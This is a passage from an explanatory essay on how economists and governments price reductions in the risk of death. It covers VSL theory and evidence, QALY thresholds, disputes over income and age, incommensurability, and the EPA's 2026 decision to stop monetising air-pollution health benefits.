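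The version without the subtraction is a little better, because it includes the money the worker would have spent on her own life. But it leaves out everything she doesn't pay for out of her wages. If she wins the lottery at 40 and leaves the factory to spend her days with her children and her garden, the formula puts her value at zero from the day she stops work, even though she may be enjoying her life more than ever and would probably now pay more for a safer car.

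## The price of a small risk of death

Most economists now use evidence such as what the lottery winner would pay for a safer car. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, argued for this approach in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Andersson and Treich, 2009) reprints his opening words, in which he said he would discuss the worth of preventing a statistical death rather than the worth of a life. He saw no reason why a man's discounted earnings should match what the man would pay to make his own death less likely.

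Schelling also changed whose opinion counts. His student Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, had tried to find the value of a pilot's life in the Air Force's own spending. According to Banzhaf's history, Carlson calculated in 1963 that the Air Force, by paying for an ejection capsule in its B-58 bomber, had valued a pilot at no less than $1.17 million to $9 million, depending on the assumptions. That was the commanders' valuation. Carlson looked as well at the extra $2,280 a year that pilots accepted for dangerous flying, but he never divided it by the risk to get a sum per life, which would have come to between $491,000 and $983,000. Schelling asked "Worth to whom?" and answered that it was to the people who might die. They would get the added safety, so their willingness to pay should settle its value, as it does for cola. (Jacques Drèze had proposed much the same thing in 1962, but he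 wrote in French, and the idea spread only after Schelling's essay.)

### From a payment to a value per life

The value of a statistical life is what someone would pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk

Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay up to $1,420 to remove it. Together they would pay up to $14.2 million (10,000 × $1,420) to prevent one death on average, although no individual has offered that much and few could. Dividing one person's $1,420 by the 1 in 10,000 risk gives the same figure.

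Economists derive the same ratio from expected utility, a standard theory of choice under risk. Let w be a worker's wealth and p her chance of surviving the year. Her wealth gives her utility u(w) if she lives and v(w) if she dies, since she may care about what she leaves to her children. Her expected utility is

p × u(w) + (1 − p) × v(w).

Now offer her a small increase e in her chance of survival, at a price c.

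- The extra safety raises her expected utility by e × [u(w) − v(w)], the added chance of living times what living is worth to her.
- The payment lowers it by about c × [p × u′(w) + (1 − p) × v′(w)], where u′ and v′ are the utility of one more dollar if she lives and if she dies.

The most she would pay is the price at which the gain and the loss are equal. Rearranging gives

VSL = c/e = [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [p × u′(w) + (1 − p) × v′(w)].

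The numerator is what the worker would lose by dying, and the denominator is what a dollar is worth to her. A richer worker has more to lose and misses a dollar less, so the numerator is larger and the denominator is smaller. The VSL therefore rises with wealth even if rich and poor people enjoy life equally.

A simple case shows how this compares with the human-capital method. If the factory worker's wealth equals her discounted earnings of $1.18 million, her utility is the square root of her wealth, and she gets no utility from leaving money behind, then her VSL is about twice her wealth, or $2.36 million. The square root is only a convenient choice, and the VSL would be higher if the value of an extra dollar fell faster as she grew richer. Andersson and Treich report that, under fairly plausible assumptions, a person's earnings set a lower bound on the VSL.

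### Why the figure fails for certain death

The VSL is a rate that holds only for very small changes in risk. The same worker, with the same square-root utility, would pay or accept the following sums.

| Risk of death this year | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to take it on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $236 | $236 |
| 1 in 10 | $224,000 | $277,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $885,000 | $3.54 million |
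| Certain | $1.18 million, all she has | No sum is enough |

For the smallest risk, both sums imply a value of $2.36 million per life. For certain death, she can pay no more than she owns, and no payment would persuade her to accept it, because she wouldn't be alive to spend the money. Multiplying her VSL by a risk of 100 percent gives neither the most she could pay nor an amount she would accept. Broome's objection to pricing small risks relies on this mismatch, since somebody in a large group will turn out to be in the bottom row, where death is certain.

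The price also depends on the starting risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay*, discuss a player of Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. People tend to feel that removing the only bullet is worth more than reducing four bullets to three, although both lower the chance of death by one sixth. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a rational player should pay more in the second case, because he still has a one-half chance of dying, and his money will be worth less to him if he does. On the square-root assumption, the factory worker would pay $361,000 to remove the only bullet and $656,000 to remove one of four. In a factory where risks are a few in 10,000, this effect is too small to matter.

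### Evidence from dangerous jobs

Roofers are more likely to die at work than clerks are. If employers have to pay extra to fill dangerous jobs, the extra pay shows what workers want in return for the risk. Researchers estimate it with a regression, a statistical method that relates pay to one feature of a job while holding other measured features constant. Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, gives the basic form:

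hourly wage = b₀ + b₁ × annual risk of death + effects of the worker's traits, the job and the region + error

The VSL comes from b₁. Suppose that workers earn 71 cents an hour more for each extra 1 in 10,000 of annual risk. Over a working year of 2,000 hours that is $1,420, which gives a VSL of $14.2 million. (Most studies use the logarithm of the wage, which fits the data better, and then calculate the VSL at the average wage.)

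Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen published an influential early study of this kind in 1976. They compared the pay of American men in 37 risky occupations, using life insurers' figures for the risk, and estimated the value of a statistical life at roughly $200,000 in late-1960s dollars. The insurers' figures included deaths unrelated to work. If bartenders die young because they drink, for example, the method counts drinking as a danger of the job, although employers don't pay them extra for that risk. Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, notes that a later review excluded studies that used such data. Many newer American studies use a government census of fatal injuries at work.

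Better death counts don't solve the other problems:

- Dangerous jobs are often also noisy, dirty and exhausting. If half of the 71 cents is really pay for the noise, the VSL is $7.1 million. Leaving out workers' skills can push the estimate the other way, because people who could earn more may take part of their advantage as a safer job.
- Workers have to know the risks. Somebody who thinks that a job is safe won't ask for extra pay, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that she puts little value on her life.
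- Workers also have to be able to refuse. In a town with one employer, a roofer may take a deadly job at the going wage because he has rent to pay. His pay then reveals more about the local labour market than about how much he wants to live.

Even a perfect study of wages would cover only workers, and air pollution mostly kills people who are older and sicker. Banzhaf thinks people might also pay more to avoid a risk they dread than to avoid an equally large risk of an ordinary accident.

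Some researchers instead study what people buy, including safer cars and bicycle helmets. A helmet buyer reveals only that her added safety is worth at least the price, and the researcher also has to guess how much she minds wearing it. Andersson and Treich mention an estimate of about $1.5 million, in 1997 prices, that Ashenfelter and Greenstone got from American speed limits. But legislators set speed limits, so this estimate uses the same approach that Carlson took with the Air Force.

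### Evidence from surveys

Researchers can survey any group of people, including pensioners, about any risk. In a contingent valuation survey, the interviewer describes a risk and a way to reduce it, then asks what the respondent would pay. Respondents never have to hand over the money, and experiments that compare hypothetical with real payments show that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Researchers often try to correct for this by keeping only the answers of people who say they are certain.

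A subtler problem is that people's answers often barely depend on the size of the risk reduction. In theory, someone should pay about twice as much for twice the cut in a small risk. Andersson (2018), in *Road Safety and Willingness to Pay*, says that studies usually reject this prediction. If people offer $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and $110 to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000, the first answer implies a VSL of $1 million and the second $550,000. A researcher could then nearly halve the estimate by asking about the larger risk.

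Corso, Hammitt and Graham tested a remedy in 2001. They asked Americans what they would pay for a side-impact airbag, describing a larger cut in risk to some than to others. Some respondents also saw a picture to help them understand the odds. An array of dots worked best, bringing answers close to the proportions that the theory predicts. Andersson and Treich add that other studies have had less success with the dots, and that people who score higher on cognitive tests give answers closer to the theory. So at least part of the problem is that people struggle with tiny probabilities. They may still have real preferences about safety, but if a survey's answers stray far from those proportions, there is little reason to trust its figure. The road-safety estimates that Andersson and Treich collected ran from $150,000 to about $36 million.

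### The studies that nobody published

The published estimates may also be too high on average. A wage study can easily produce a VSL that is negative or indistinguishable from zero by chance. Its author may decide that something went wrong and not publish the result, or a journal may reject it. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks more plausible and gets published. Researchers can estimate the size of this publication bias by checking how much higher the values from imprecise studies are than those from precise ones.

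Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles made this correction in 2012, using the best estimate from each of 39 wage studies. It cut the average estimate by 70 to 80 percent, to about $1.1 million. At that value the guard would be worth $220,000, and most official safety spending would look extravagant.

Viscusi, who has written more wage studies than almost anyone, thinks the large correction comes from the choice of estimates. *The Role of Publication Selection Bias in Estimates* compares all 1,025 estimates from 68 studies with the one estimate from each study that its author seemed to trust most. The averages were almost the same, at $12.0 million for the full set and $12.2 million for the authors' favourites. After correction for publication bias, they fell to $8.1 million and $3.5 million. Viscusi concludes that authors pick favourites that agree with earlier work, and that American agencies'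 values are sound. He also finds no statistically significant bias in wage studies that use the newer census of deaths.

His explanation is plausible but open to doubt. A study that reports 50 variations on one analysis adds 50 estimates to the full set, and they are far from independent. Its author may also have good reasons to trust one result over the other 49. Surveys aren't a more reliable alternative, since publication bias appears to account for about 90 percent of the average value in published survey estimates.

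Banzhaf responds to the disagreement by combining the reviews. He gives each a weight and draws at random from their results. His central value is $8.0 million in 2019 prices, with a 90 percent interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. He acknowledges that the weights are his own judgement. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the reviews share. But the width of the interval fairly reflects how much economists know.

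### Official values and the guard

Governments still have to choose a value. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department gets the newer figure by adjusting the 2012 value for changes in prices and real incomes, not from new evidence that Americans fear death more.

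Other American agencies use similar figures, though they get them in different ways. In 2019 prices, Banzhaf gives $10.8 million for the health department, $10.9 million for transportation and $11.2 million for the EPA. The transportation figure is an average of nine wage studies, while the EPA's comes from 26 studies, the newest of them from 1991. (The EPA has stopped applying its figure to air pollution, a decision that Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, criticise.)

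The factory guard averts 0.2 expected deaths. At $14.2 million per death averted, its benefit is 0.2 × $14.2 million = $2.84 million. That is $1.84 million more than it costs, so the owner should install it.

The calculation is easier to judge from one worker's position. The guard costs $1,000 for each of the 1,000 workers and cuts each one's risk of death by 2 in 10,000. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the average worker would pay $2,840 for that reduction, and at the break-even value of $5 million she would pay exactly $1,000. An owner who distrusts the official figure could ask the workers how much they would pay, although their answers would have all the faults of a survey.

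The workers' families would also pay something for the guard, but the economist Theodore Bergstrom pointed out a difficulty with adding that amount to the benefit. A husband who cares about his wife's wellbeing as she sees it cares about both her safety and the money she gives up for it. He is glad if the guard is worth more to her than it costs her and sorry if it's worth less, so counting his feelings doesn't change whether the guard is worth buying. They would strengthen the case for it only if he cared about her safety and ignored everything else she wants.

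Other governments would decide differently. Australia's official value for 2025 is A$5.87 million, or about US$3.8 million. The table compares it with the American figures.

| Where the value comes from | Value of a statistical life | Benefit of the guard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | $2.84 million | Buy |
| Viscusi, all estimates, corrected | $8.1 million | $1.62 million | Buy |
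| Banzhaf, central value | $8.0 million | $1.60 million | Buy |
| Australian government | about $3.8 million | about $760,000 | Refuse |
| Viscusi, authors' favourites, corrected | $3.5 million | $700,000 | Refuse |
| Banzhaf, bottom of the interval | $2.4 million | $480,000 | Refuse |

Viscusi's values are in 2015 prices and Banzhaf's in 2019 prices. Adjusting for inflation since then would not reverse any of the decisions, but it would raise the $3.5 million to about $4.8 million, just short of break-even. Most of the gap between the Australian and American values comes from which studies each government chose to rely on. Australians are not much poorer than Americans, and nothing suggests that they value staying alive only a third as much.

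### A year of good health

Health services usually count years instead of lives. Their unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. A drug that gives a patient four more years at a quality of 0.5 provides two QALYs. If the drug costs £60,000, the price is £30,000 per QALY.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what treatments to fund, long regarded £20,000–£30,000 per QALY as acceptable value for money. In December 2025 the British government announced an agreement with the United States on drug prices that raised the range to £25,000–£35,000.

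The guard would fail this test. Suppose a worker who escapes death has another 40 years in full health. NICE discounts future health at 3.5 percent a year, so the 40 years count as about 21.4. The guard averts 0.2 deaths, so it gains about 4.3 QALYs at about $234,000 each. This is around £175,000, or five times the top of the range.

NICE's range isn't meant to measure what people would pay for their own safety, so it doesn't show that the British value a life at a fraction of the American price. The health service has a limited budget, so money for a new drug has to come from other patients' care. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the service was gaining an extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spent. If that is right, a drug that costs £35,000 per QALY takes away more than two and a half QALYs from other patients for each one it provides. The British Treasury,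 which appraises policies outside the health service, values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, because there it wants to know what people would pay.

Saving a 20-year-old gains far more QALYs than saving an 80-year-old, and prolonging the life of someone with a lasting disability gains fewer than prolonging the life of someone in full health. Disability groups object strongly to the lower value this gives to extending disabled people's lives, and American law has restricted Medicare's use of cost-per-QALY thresholds since 2010. NICE's defenders reply that without the quality weights, a treatment that relieves pain or restores sight but adds no years would count for nothing.

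### Rich and poor countries

The VSL rises with wealth, so it varies widely between countries. Viscusi's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* gives averages of $107,000 for low-income countries, $420,000 for lower-middle-income, $1.2 million for upper-middle-income and $6.4 million for high-income ones. At those values, the benefit of the guard would be $21,400, $84,000, $240,000 and $1.28 million, so the same machine with the same risk would get a guard only in high-income countries.

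The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which it changes when income changes by 1 percent. The US Department of Transportation uses an elasticity of 1, at which halving a person's income halves the VSL. The EPA uses 0.4, at which the same drop in income lowers the VSL by only about a quarter. The choice of elasticity makes little difference when updating a figure for a small rise in wages within one country, but a very large difference when converting an American figure into one for Malawi.

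These differences caused an international row in 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, was preparing a chapter on the economic damage from global warming. The studies it drew on valued a statistical life at about $1.5 million in rich countries and at a tenth of that or less in the poorest. Most of the people warming would kill lived in poor countries, so the low values made the total damage look smaller. The Global Commons Institute, a small campaigning group in London, publicised the figures, and delegates from India and other developing countries objected. The economists, led by David Pearce, refused to change the chapter. The governments distanced themselves from the valuations in the summary they approved.

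Pearce's side had a reasonable argument about willingness to pay. A worker who earns $1,000 a year wouldn't give up a year's pay for a guard that cuts her risk by 2 in 10,000, and a government that made her do so would leave her worse off in her own judgment. But that argument holds only if the person who gets the safety also pays for it. Poor countries had produced little of the pollution, and the main question was how much rich countries should spend to stop harming them. A Bangladeshi farmer's ability to pay for his own protection is a poor guide to how much a German power company should pay to avoid endangering him.

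### The old and the young

Valuing lives differently by age causes similar trouble within a single country. In 2003 the EPA analysed an air-pollution plan called Clear Skies, and one version of its figures valued the deaths of older people 37 percent lower. Critics called this the "senior death discount", members of Congress took up the complaint, and the agency retreated. Economists accused Congress of meddling with rational policy. According to Banzhaf, the sociologist Marion Fourcade replied that economists were only one voice in a political debate, and that the public was entitled to find the whole exercise demeaning.

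The discount rested on the common-sense idea that the VSL should be lower for old people because they have fewer years to lose. The theory of the VSL doesn't firmly support this, since old people may also have savings and few other things to spend them on. Andersson and Treich report that the VSL could rise and fall with a person's spending over a lifetime, and some studies find that it rises until middle age and then falls.

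In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission made the opposite adjustment for children, issuing guidance that doubled the value for anyone under 18, to $26 million, in its sensitivity analyses. These analyses check how far a result depends on a particular assumption. A safety rule that costs $4 million and is expected to prevent 0.2 deaths would fail a cost-benefit test at $13 million a life, because its benefit would be only $2.6 million. Doubling the value raises the benefit to $5.2 million, so the rule would pass.

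The commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it said that the doubling relied on only four surveys, whose respondents included parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. The surveys covered deaths from illnesses such as cancer, and none covered dangerous products. The commission also objected that a person's value would halve on her 18th birthday, that a court might strike down rules based on the figure, and that it would appear to be inflating benefits to get the rules it wanted.

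The criticism of the evidence is fair, but it also applies to using a single value. Children don't earn wages, and researchers ask parents what they would pay to protect a child, so the answers show what the child's safety is worth to the parents. If four surveys are too few to show that a child's VSL is double an adult's, they are also too few to show that it's the same. The commission went back to one figure for all ages mainly because other agencies use one.

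### Whether everyone should have the same figure

The case for a common figure is partly practical. Nobody can measure the differences between groups well enough to defend them in court, and an agency that may adjust the value for each rule can get almost any answer it wants. But most people who favour a common figure do so because they think a government should protect its citizens equally. If the VSL rose with income, a transport department would spend more, including money from cleaners' taxes, to prevent a death on a flight full of executives than on a night bus full of cleaners.

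There is also an economic argument for equal values. Suppose one worker earns $60,000 and would pay $1,000 for the guard, while another earns $6,000 and would pay $100. If a dollar matters ten times as much to the poorer worker, both are offering to give up the same amount of wellbeing. An analyst who weights each dollar by how much it matters to the person paying it will therefore value the guard equally for both.

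But the weights have to apply to the costs as well. If the poorer worker has to pay the $1,000 cost of her own protection, that $1,000 also counts ten times as much, and the guard is as bad a bargain for her as before. A common figure helps her when somebody else pays, but if she pays through lower wages or higher prices, it makes her buy safety with money she would rather spend on food or rent. Defenders of separate values are right about this, and it's their best argument.

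Andersson and Treich show that, on the standard theory, a single average VSL is efficient only if the government can adjust everyone's taxes freely and the people who gain most safety don't have unusually high or low VSLs. The first condition never holds, and the second often doesn't. They note that weighting would correct the bias, but that there is no obvious choice of weights and most economists prefer to use none.

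Age is different because the benefit itself varies. A rule that gives a 90-year-old a few more months does less for her than a rule that gives a child 80 years, even if neither pays anything. A common value per life ignores this difference, while a common value per year, such as the A$253,000 that Australia uses, accounts for it. Governments therefore have to choose between treating all lives equally and treating all years equally. Australia's figures for a life and for a year are consistent if a typical life has about 40 years left, discounted at 3 percent. On the same basis, eight remaining years would be worth about A$1.8 million, less than a third of the official value of a life.

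## What follows from refusing to set a price

An owner who dislikes all of these figures can refuse to choose one, but still has to decide whether to buy the guard. On a cost-benefit test, buying it makes sense only if averting a death is worth at least the break-even value of $5 million, and turning it down only if averting a death is worth no more than that. Many economists conclude that nobody can avoid having a price for a life. The owner's decisions imply one, and anyone who knows the costs and the risks can estimate it.

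### Crossing the road for five dollars

The argument assumes that a person's preferences have three features:

- They are complete, which means that she can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- They are transitive. If she prefers a first option to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
- They are continuous. If she ranks three options from best to worst, she would give up the middle one for a gamble between the other two, as long as the chance of the worst is small enough.

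Continuity can look absurd when the worst option is death. Suppose the three options are gaining $5, gaining nothing, and dying. A person who saw a five-dollar note across a quiet street would probably cross to get it, even though people occasionally die crossing quiet streets and hardly anyone would say they would risk their life for $5.

Suppose that crossing carries a 1 in 10 million risk of death. By crossing for $5 she accepts that risk at a rate of $50 million per expected death ($5 × 10,000,000). If she wouldn't cross for ten cents, and only the danger puts her off, her rate is at least $1 million. Varying the sum or the risk will eventually find a point at which she is indifferent. If p is the chance of death at that point, expected utility theory (which adds an assumption about how people evaluate gambles) gives

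(1 − p) × u(richer) + p × u(dead) = u(as she is),

which rearranges to

u(as she is) − u(dead) = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [u(richer) − u(as she is)].

If p is 1 in a million, staying alive is worth 999,999 times as much to her as the extra $5. Because that multiple is finite, she has an exchange rate between money and risk. The rate holds only for small risks, so it doesn't imply that she would sell her life for $5 million.

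She may have crossed without thinking about the danger, in which case we learn very little from her crossing. But the argument depends only on whether she would still cross if she knew the odds, and most people probably would.

### What a budget reveals

The same reasoning applies to governments. Suppose that a safety agency is considering three programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
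|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 10 | $1 million |
| B | $20 million | 5 | $4 million |
| C | $50 million | 2 | $25 million |

If the agency funds A and B but declines C, it implies that saving a life is worth between $4 million and $25 million. This assumes that it believed the estimates, could have paid for C and cared only about lives and costs. If the law barred it from running C, declining C would not be evidence of how it valued a life.

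Now suppose that it funds A and C but declines B. It spends $60 million to save 12 lives, when A and B together would have saved 15 for $30 million. No value of a life could justify that choice. Even somebody who thinks that lives are beyond price should accept this criticism, because it doesn't require converting lives into money.

A fixed budget also creates a price, whether or not anyone chooses one. If the agency has $25 million and can run part of a programme, it should fund all of A and three-quarters of B. Another $1 million would save a quarter of a life, so saving one more life would cost $4 million. Economists call this the shadow price of the budget limit. With a budget of $40 million, the agency would be funding part of C, and the shadow price would be $25 million. The York economists' figure of about £13,000 per QALY is a shadow price for the English health service.

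Different parts of government have paid very different amounts to save lives. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared more than 500 American life-saving measures. The median cost per year of life saved, in 1993 prices, was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. Some measures saved money, while others cost more than $10 billion per life-year. A year later Tengs and John Graham estimated, from 185 of the measures, that spending the same money on the cheapest ones could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year, roughly doubling the number prevented.

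These costs are now only of historical interest, and even at the time they were weaker evidence of waste than they seemed. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected that the government had never adopted many of the expensive environmental measures in the data. A government that declines to spend $10 billion to save a year of life could place almost any value on that year. The spread in costs shows inconsistency only where agencies paid for expensive measures and left cheap ones unfunded.

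### Putting life first

Someone can escape the argument by rejecting continuity and giving life lexical priority over money, so that any reduction in the risk of death, however small, outweighs any amount of money. Somebody who ranked them this way would leave the five dollars where it was. The factory owner would have to buy the guard, then a second guard in case the first failed, and then anything else that made a death even slightly less likely. Money could go to other purposes only when nothing on sale would make anyone safer, which would never happen.

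A defender of this ranking could reply that money keeps people alive too. A country that spent everything on crash barriers would have no food, so to follow the ranking it would have to stop once the next dollar could save as many lives elsewhere. This is right, but it gives life a finite price again, set by how many other lives the money could save. The ranking also leaves no money for concerts, holidays or any schooling that doesn't help people live longer, and most people who call life priceless would not want to live like that.

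### Ignoring small risks

A more moderate rule gives life priority only when the risk is above a threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, and ignores smaller risks. This would let people cross roads. But if each factory worker faces 20 separate hazards, each with a 1 in 20,000 risk of death, the owner may ignore every one of them. Together, the hazards give each worker a risk of about 1 in 1,000, so on average one of the 1,000 workers will die. That risk is more than three times the risk from the unguarded machine.

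The result also depends on how someone counts the hazards. An owner who treated each of the machine's six moving parts as a separate hazard could divide its 3 in 10,000 risk into six risks of 1 in 20,000 and ignore them all. Adding the risks together before applying the threshold would prevent this. But everyone's total risk of death is well above 1 in 10,000, so no risk could then be ignored.

Thresholds are still useful in practice. A regulator with a small staff can reasonably decline to study a one-in-a-billion risk because its staff could save more lives by studying something else. But that is a judgement about costs and benefits, and it would change if studying the risk took little enough staff time.

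### Setting a limit on risk

The owner could instead follow a rule that no worker may face a risk above 1 in 10,000 from the machine. The guard lowers the risk from 3 in 10,000 to exactly that limit, so the owner must install it or shut the machine down, even if the guard costs $100 million, or $500 million per death averted. Once the guard is in place, however, the rule lets the owner refuse a $1,000 warning light that would halve the remaining risk, averting 0.05 expected deaths at $20,000 per death averted.

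Somebody also has to choose the limit. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would be safer but more expensive, and a person who rejects it because of the expense has put a price on the extra deaths, though the price is harder to see because it is implicit in the limit.

Limits are still useful because a price per death ignores who bears the risk, so it could let an owner leave three workers in great danger if protecting them was expensive. A limit guarantees each of them some protection. Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines the two approaches by treating a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year as the most that a worker should normally face, treating a risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and weighing cost against risk in between. Most decisions about safety at work fall between these two levels, where something like a price is still necessary.

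The US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air-quality standards, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*. The Trump administration nevertheless asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles, or soot, arguing that the agency should have considered costs. The court refused in June 2026, according to Shepardson and Volcovici in *U.S. court rejects EPA bid to ease regulations for coal-fired power plants*.

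Air just below the limit is still harmful. Hubbell and Krupnick point out in their reply to the EPA for the think tank Resources for the Future that the agency accepted evidence that the pollution causes deaths with no safe level. They regard the choice of a safety margin as a policy decision that science can't settle. In 2024 the agency expected the new limit to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032, with net benefits of up to $46 billion and up to $77 of benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $600 million, or roughly $135,000 per death prevented on the most favourable estimate. That is low by any official American value of a life, but it doesn't explain why the agency chose 9 micrograms rather than 8. If the official who chose the limit ignored cost, as the law requires, a price that an economist later calculates from it doesn't show what the official thought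 a life was worth.

### Goods with no common measure

Some philosophers think this gap between a calculated price and anyone's actual judgement is quite general. They reject completeness, the assumption that a person can always rank two options or call them equal. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good.

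The main argument that two options can be unequal even when neither is better uses a small improvement to one of them. Suppose an official can spend $6 million either on a programme that saves one life or on repairing schools, and after careful thought she considers neither better. Then the life-saving programme becomes $10,000 cheaper. If the options had been equal, the saving would have made the programme better, but she may reasonably still consider neither better. In that case they weren't equal, and choosing one wouldn't show how many repaired classrooms she thinks a life is worth.

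Ruth Chang, another philosopher, thinks such options can still be compared because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Broome argues instead that the word "better" is vague in these cases, much as "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair. The disagreement matters for the theory of value, but on all three views the official can choose rationally without an exact rate of exchange.

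If they are right, the usual inference from the three programmes is too strong. Declining C showed only that the agency did not consider C better than the other uses of $50 million. The agency may not have considered C worse, and there may be no figure between $4 million and $25 million at which it would be indifferent. An economist can still calculate the range, but it describes the agency's spending and not necessarily its values.

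But incommensurability doesn't remove prices altogether. Almost everyone agrees that a government should spend $1,000 to save a life and should not spend its whole budget to extend one life by a minute. An official might therefore be sure that programmes costing less than $3 million per life are worth funding and that those costing more than $30 million are not, but have no settled view about the rest. She has a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one, and the road-crossing argument still applies at the edges of that range.

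Her decisions can also waste money when taken together. In January she turns down a programme that would save one life for $6 million, and in June she funds another that saves one life for $20 million. Both costs are within her range, so each decision is defensible by itself, but she could have saved the same number of lives for $14 million less by funding the first programme instead of the second. To avoid this, she has to remember her earlier choices or adopt a rate and stick to it.

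The economists are right that an agency making many such decisions needs something that works like a price, but Raz and Chang are also right that the agency may have to choose the figure rather than discover it. An official who adopts $10 million per life commits to spending money consistently. She doesn't have to believe that a life is worth $10 million, just as a city can set a speed limit of 30 miles an hour without believing that 31 is reckless.

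### The EPA's turbine rule

In January 2026, the EPA decided to stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air. It first applied the decision in *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule that limits nitrogen oxides from new turbines, most of which burn gas to generate electricity or drive machinery. In the air, nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, which can cause asthma attacks, heart and lung disease and early death.

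The EPA used to estimate how many deaths and illnesses a rule like this would prevent. It then valued each prevented death at about $11.7 million and the illnesses separately, and compared the total with the costs. In its economic analysis of the final rule, the EPA (2026) gave only tons of emissions and a description of the illnesses. It didn't estimate the number of deaths or put a value on preventing them.

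The agency did put the costs in dollars. Stricter limits on some turbines would cost $19.4 million, at a 3 percent discount rate. Looser limits on certain large, efficient turbines would save their owners between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, mostly in fuel. The agency concluded that the rule would save a net $33.8 million to $87 million. It expected nitrogen oxide emissions to rise in 2027 but to be 15 to 296 tons a year lower by 2032.

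These totals cover different periods. The agency counted fuel savings over each efficient turbine's 30-year life, but it counted the costs of the stricter limits and all changes in emissions only through 2032. Looser limits allow those turbines to emit more for as long as they run, so the analysis includes the savings after 2032 but not the extra pollution from the same years.

#### Uncertainty as a reason

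The EPA's stated reason was that its old figures gave the public a "false sense of precision". It particularly criticised a shortcut that multiplies tons of pollution by an average health benefit per ton. A ton emitted upwind of a city does more harm than one emitted in a desert, and the weather affects how much ozone or soot each ton produces. The agency also thought health effects were harder to estimate now that the air was cleaner. It proposed to study whether to separate harm above the national air-quality standards from harm below them, and said it would return to money values once it was confident enough in its models.

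Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA had reported this uncertainty for decades. Its software produced both a central estimate and a range for likely deaths and their money value, and outside scientific panels repeatedly reviewed and supported the methods. They also object that the agency questioned only the benefit estimates. Costs are uncertain too, because companies often find cheaper ways to comply than predicted, but the analysis discussed costs in only six lines and included no error range for them.

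The agency's complaint about the average per ton is reasonable, but it justifies reporting a wide range or modeling the pollution properly, not leaving out the result. According to a petition by the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups, the agency had estimated that the stricter version of the rule it proposed in 2024 would bring health benefits of $107 million to $505 million. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* gives a higher maximum, $670 million. A fivefold range is very imprecise, but even its lowest value is well above zero.

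A biological threshold would also differ from the ethical thresholds discussed above. If soot below 9 micrograms really did no harm, leaving it out would be correct whatever the value of a life. If it does harm that scientists find hard to measure, leaving it out ignores a small risk to a very large number of people. Hubbell and Krupnick report that nearly all the experts the EPA consulted thought the evidence pointed to harm with no threshold, though the size of the effect is less certain in very clean air.

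#### Whether "no value" means zero

Arnold & Porter quotes a New York Times headline, "Trump's E.P.A. Has Put a Value on Human Life: Zero Dollars", and argues that it misunderstands the law. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to base turbine limits on the best proven system, taking its cost into account, and a federal court held in 1973 that this doesn't require a cost-benefit analysis. Only presidential orders require one, and courts don't enforce them. If the agency never weighs health benefits against costs to reach its decision, omitting the benefits doesn't in effect set them at zero.

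In practice, a missing value can still be treated as zero. The petitioners say that the agency cited the rule's cost savings as a reason for weakening its 2024 proposal. They also found a case in which the agency compared two harms without a common measure. The agency had proposed requiring a catalyst on many turbines to remove nitrogen oxides, but catalysts release some ammonia, which, like nitrogen oxides, helps to form soot. In the final rule, it dropped the requirement for most of those turbines, partly because of the ammonia. Compared with the proposal, this avoids 178 tons of ammonia in 2032 but adds at least 2,363 tons of nitrogen oxides.

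The tonnages alone don't show whether that was a good exchange. The Environmental Defense Fund points out that the agency had already compared the two pollutants in monetary terms for the proposal and found that the stricter limits would do much more good than harm. The agency also considered cost, so its decision doesn't reveal an exact exchange rate between the pollutants. But it did weigh one against the other, and without the health estimates it could not tell how many lives its decision would save or lose.

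The same problem affects the decision to loosen the limits for efficient turbines. At $11.7 million per death, savings of $53.2 million to $106.4 million would offset about 4.5 to 9 deaths. Leaving illness aside, the change would pass the old test only if the extra pollution killed fewer people than that over the turbines' lives. The agency didn't estimate the deaths, so nobody can work out from its analysis what price per death the decision implies. The change could save $100,000 for each extra death, or $100 million. The agency also can't defend the decision by arguing that health and money can't be compared, because it said only that its estimates were too uncertain.

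#### Lawsuits and later rules

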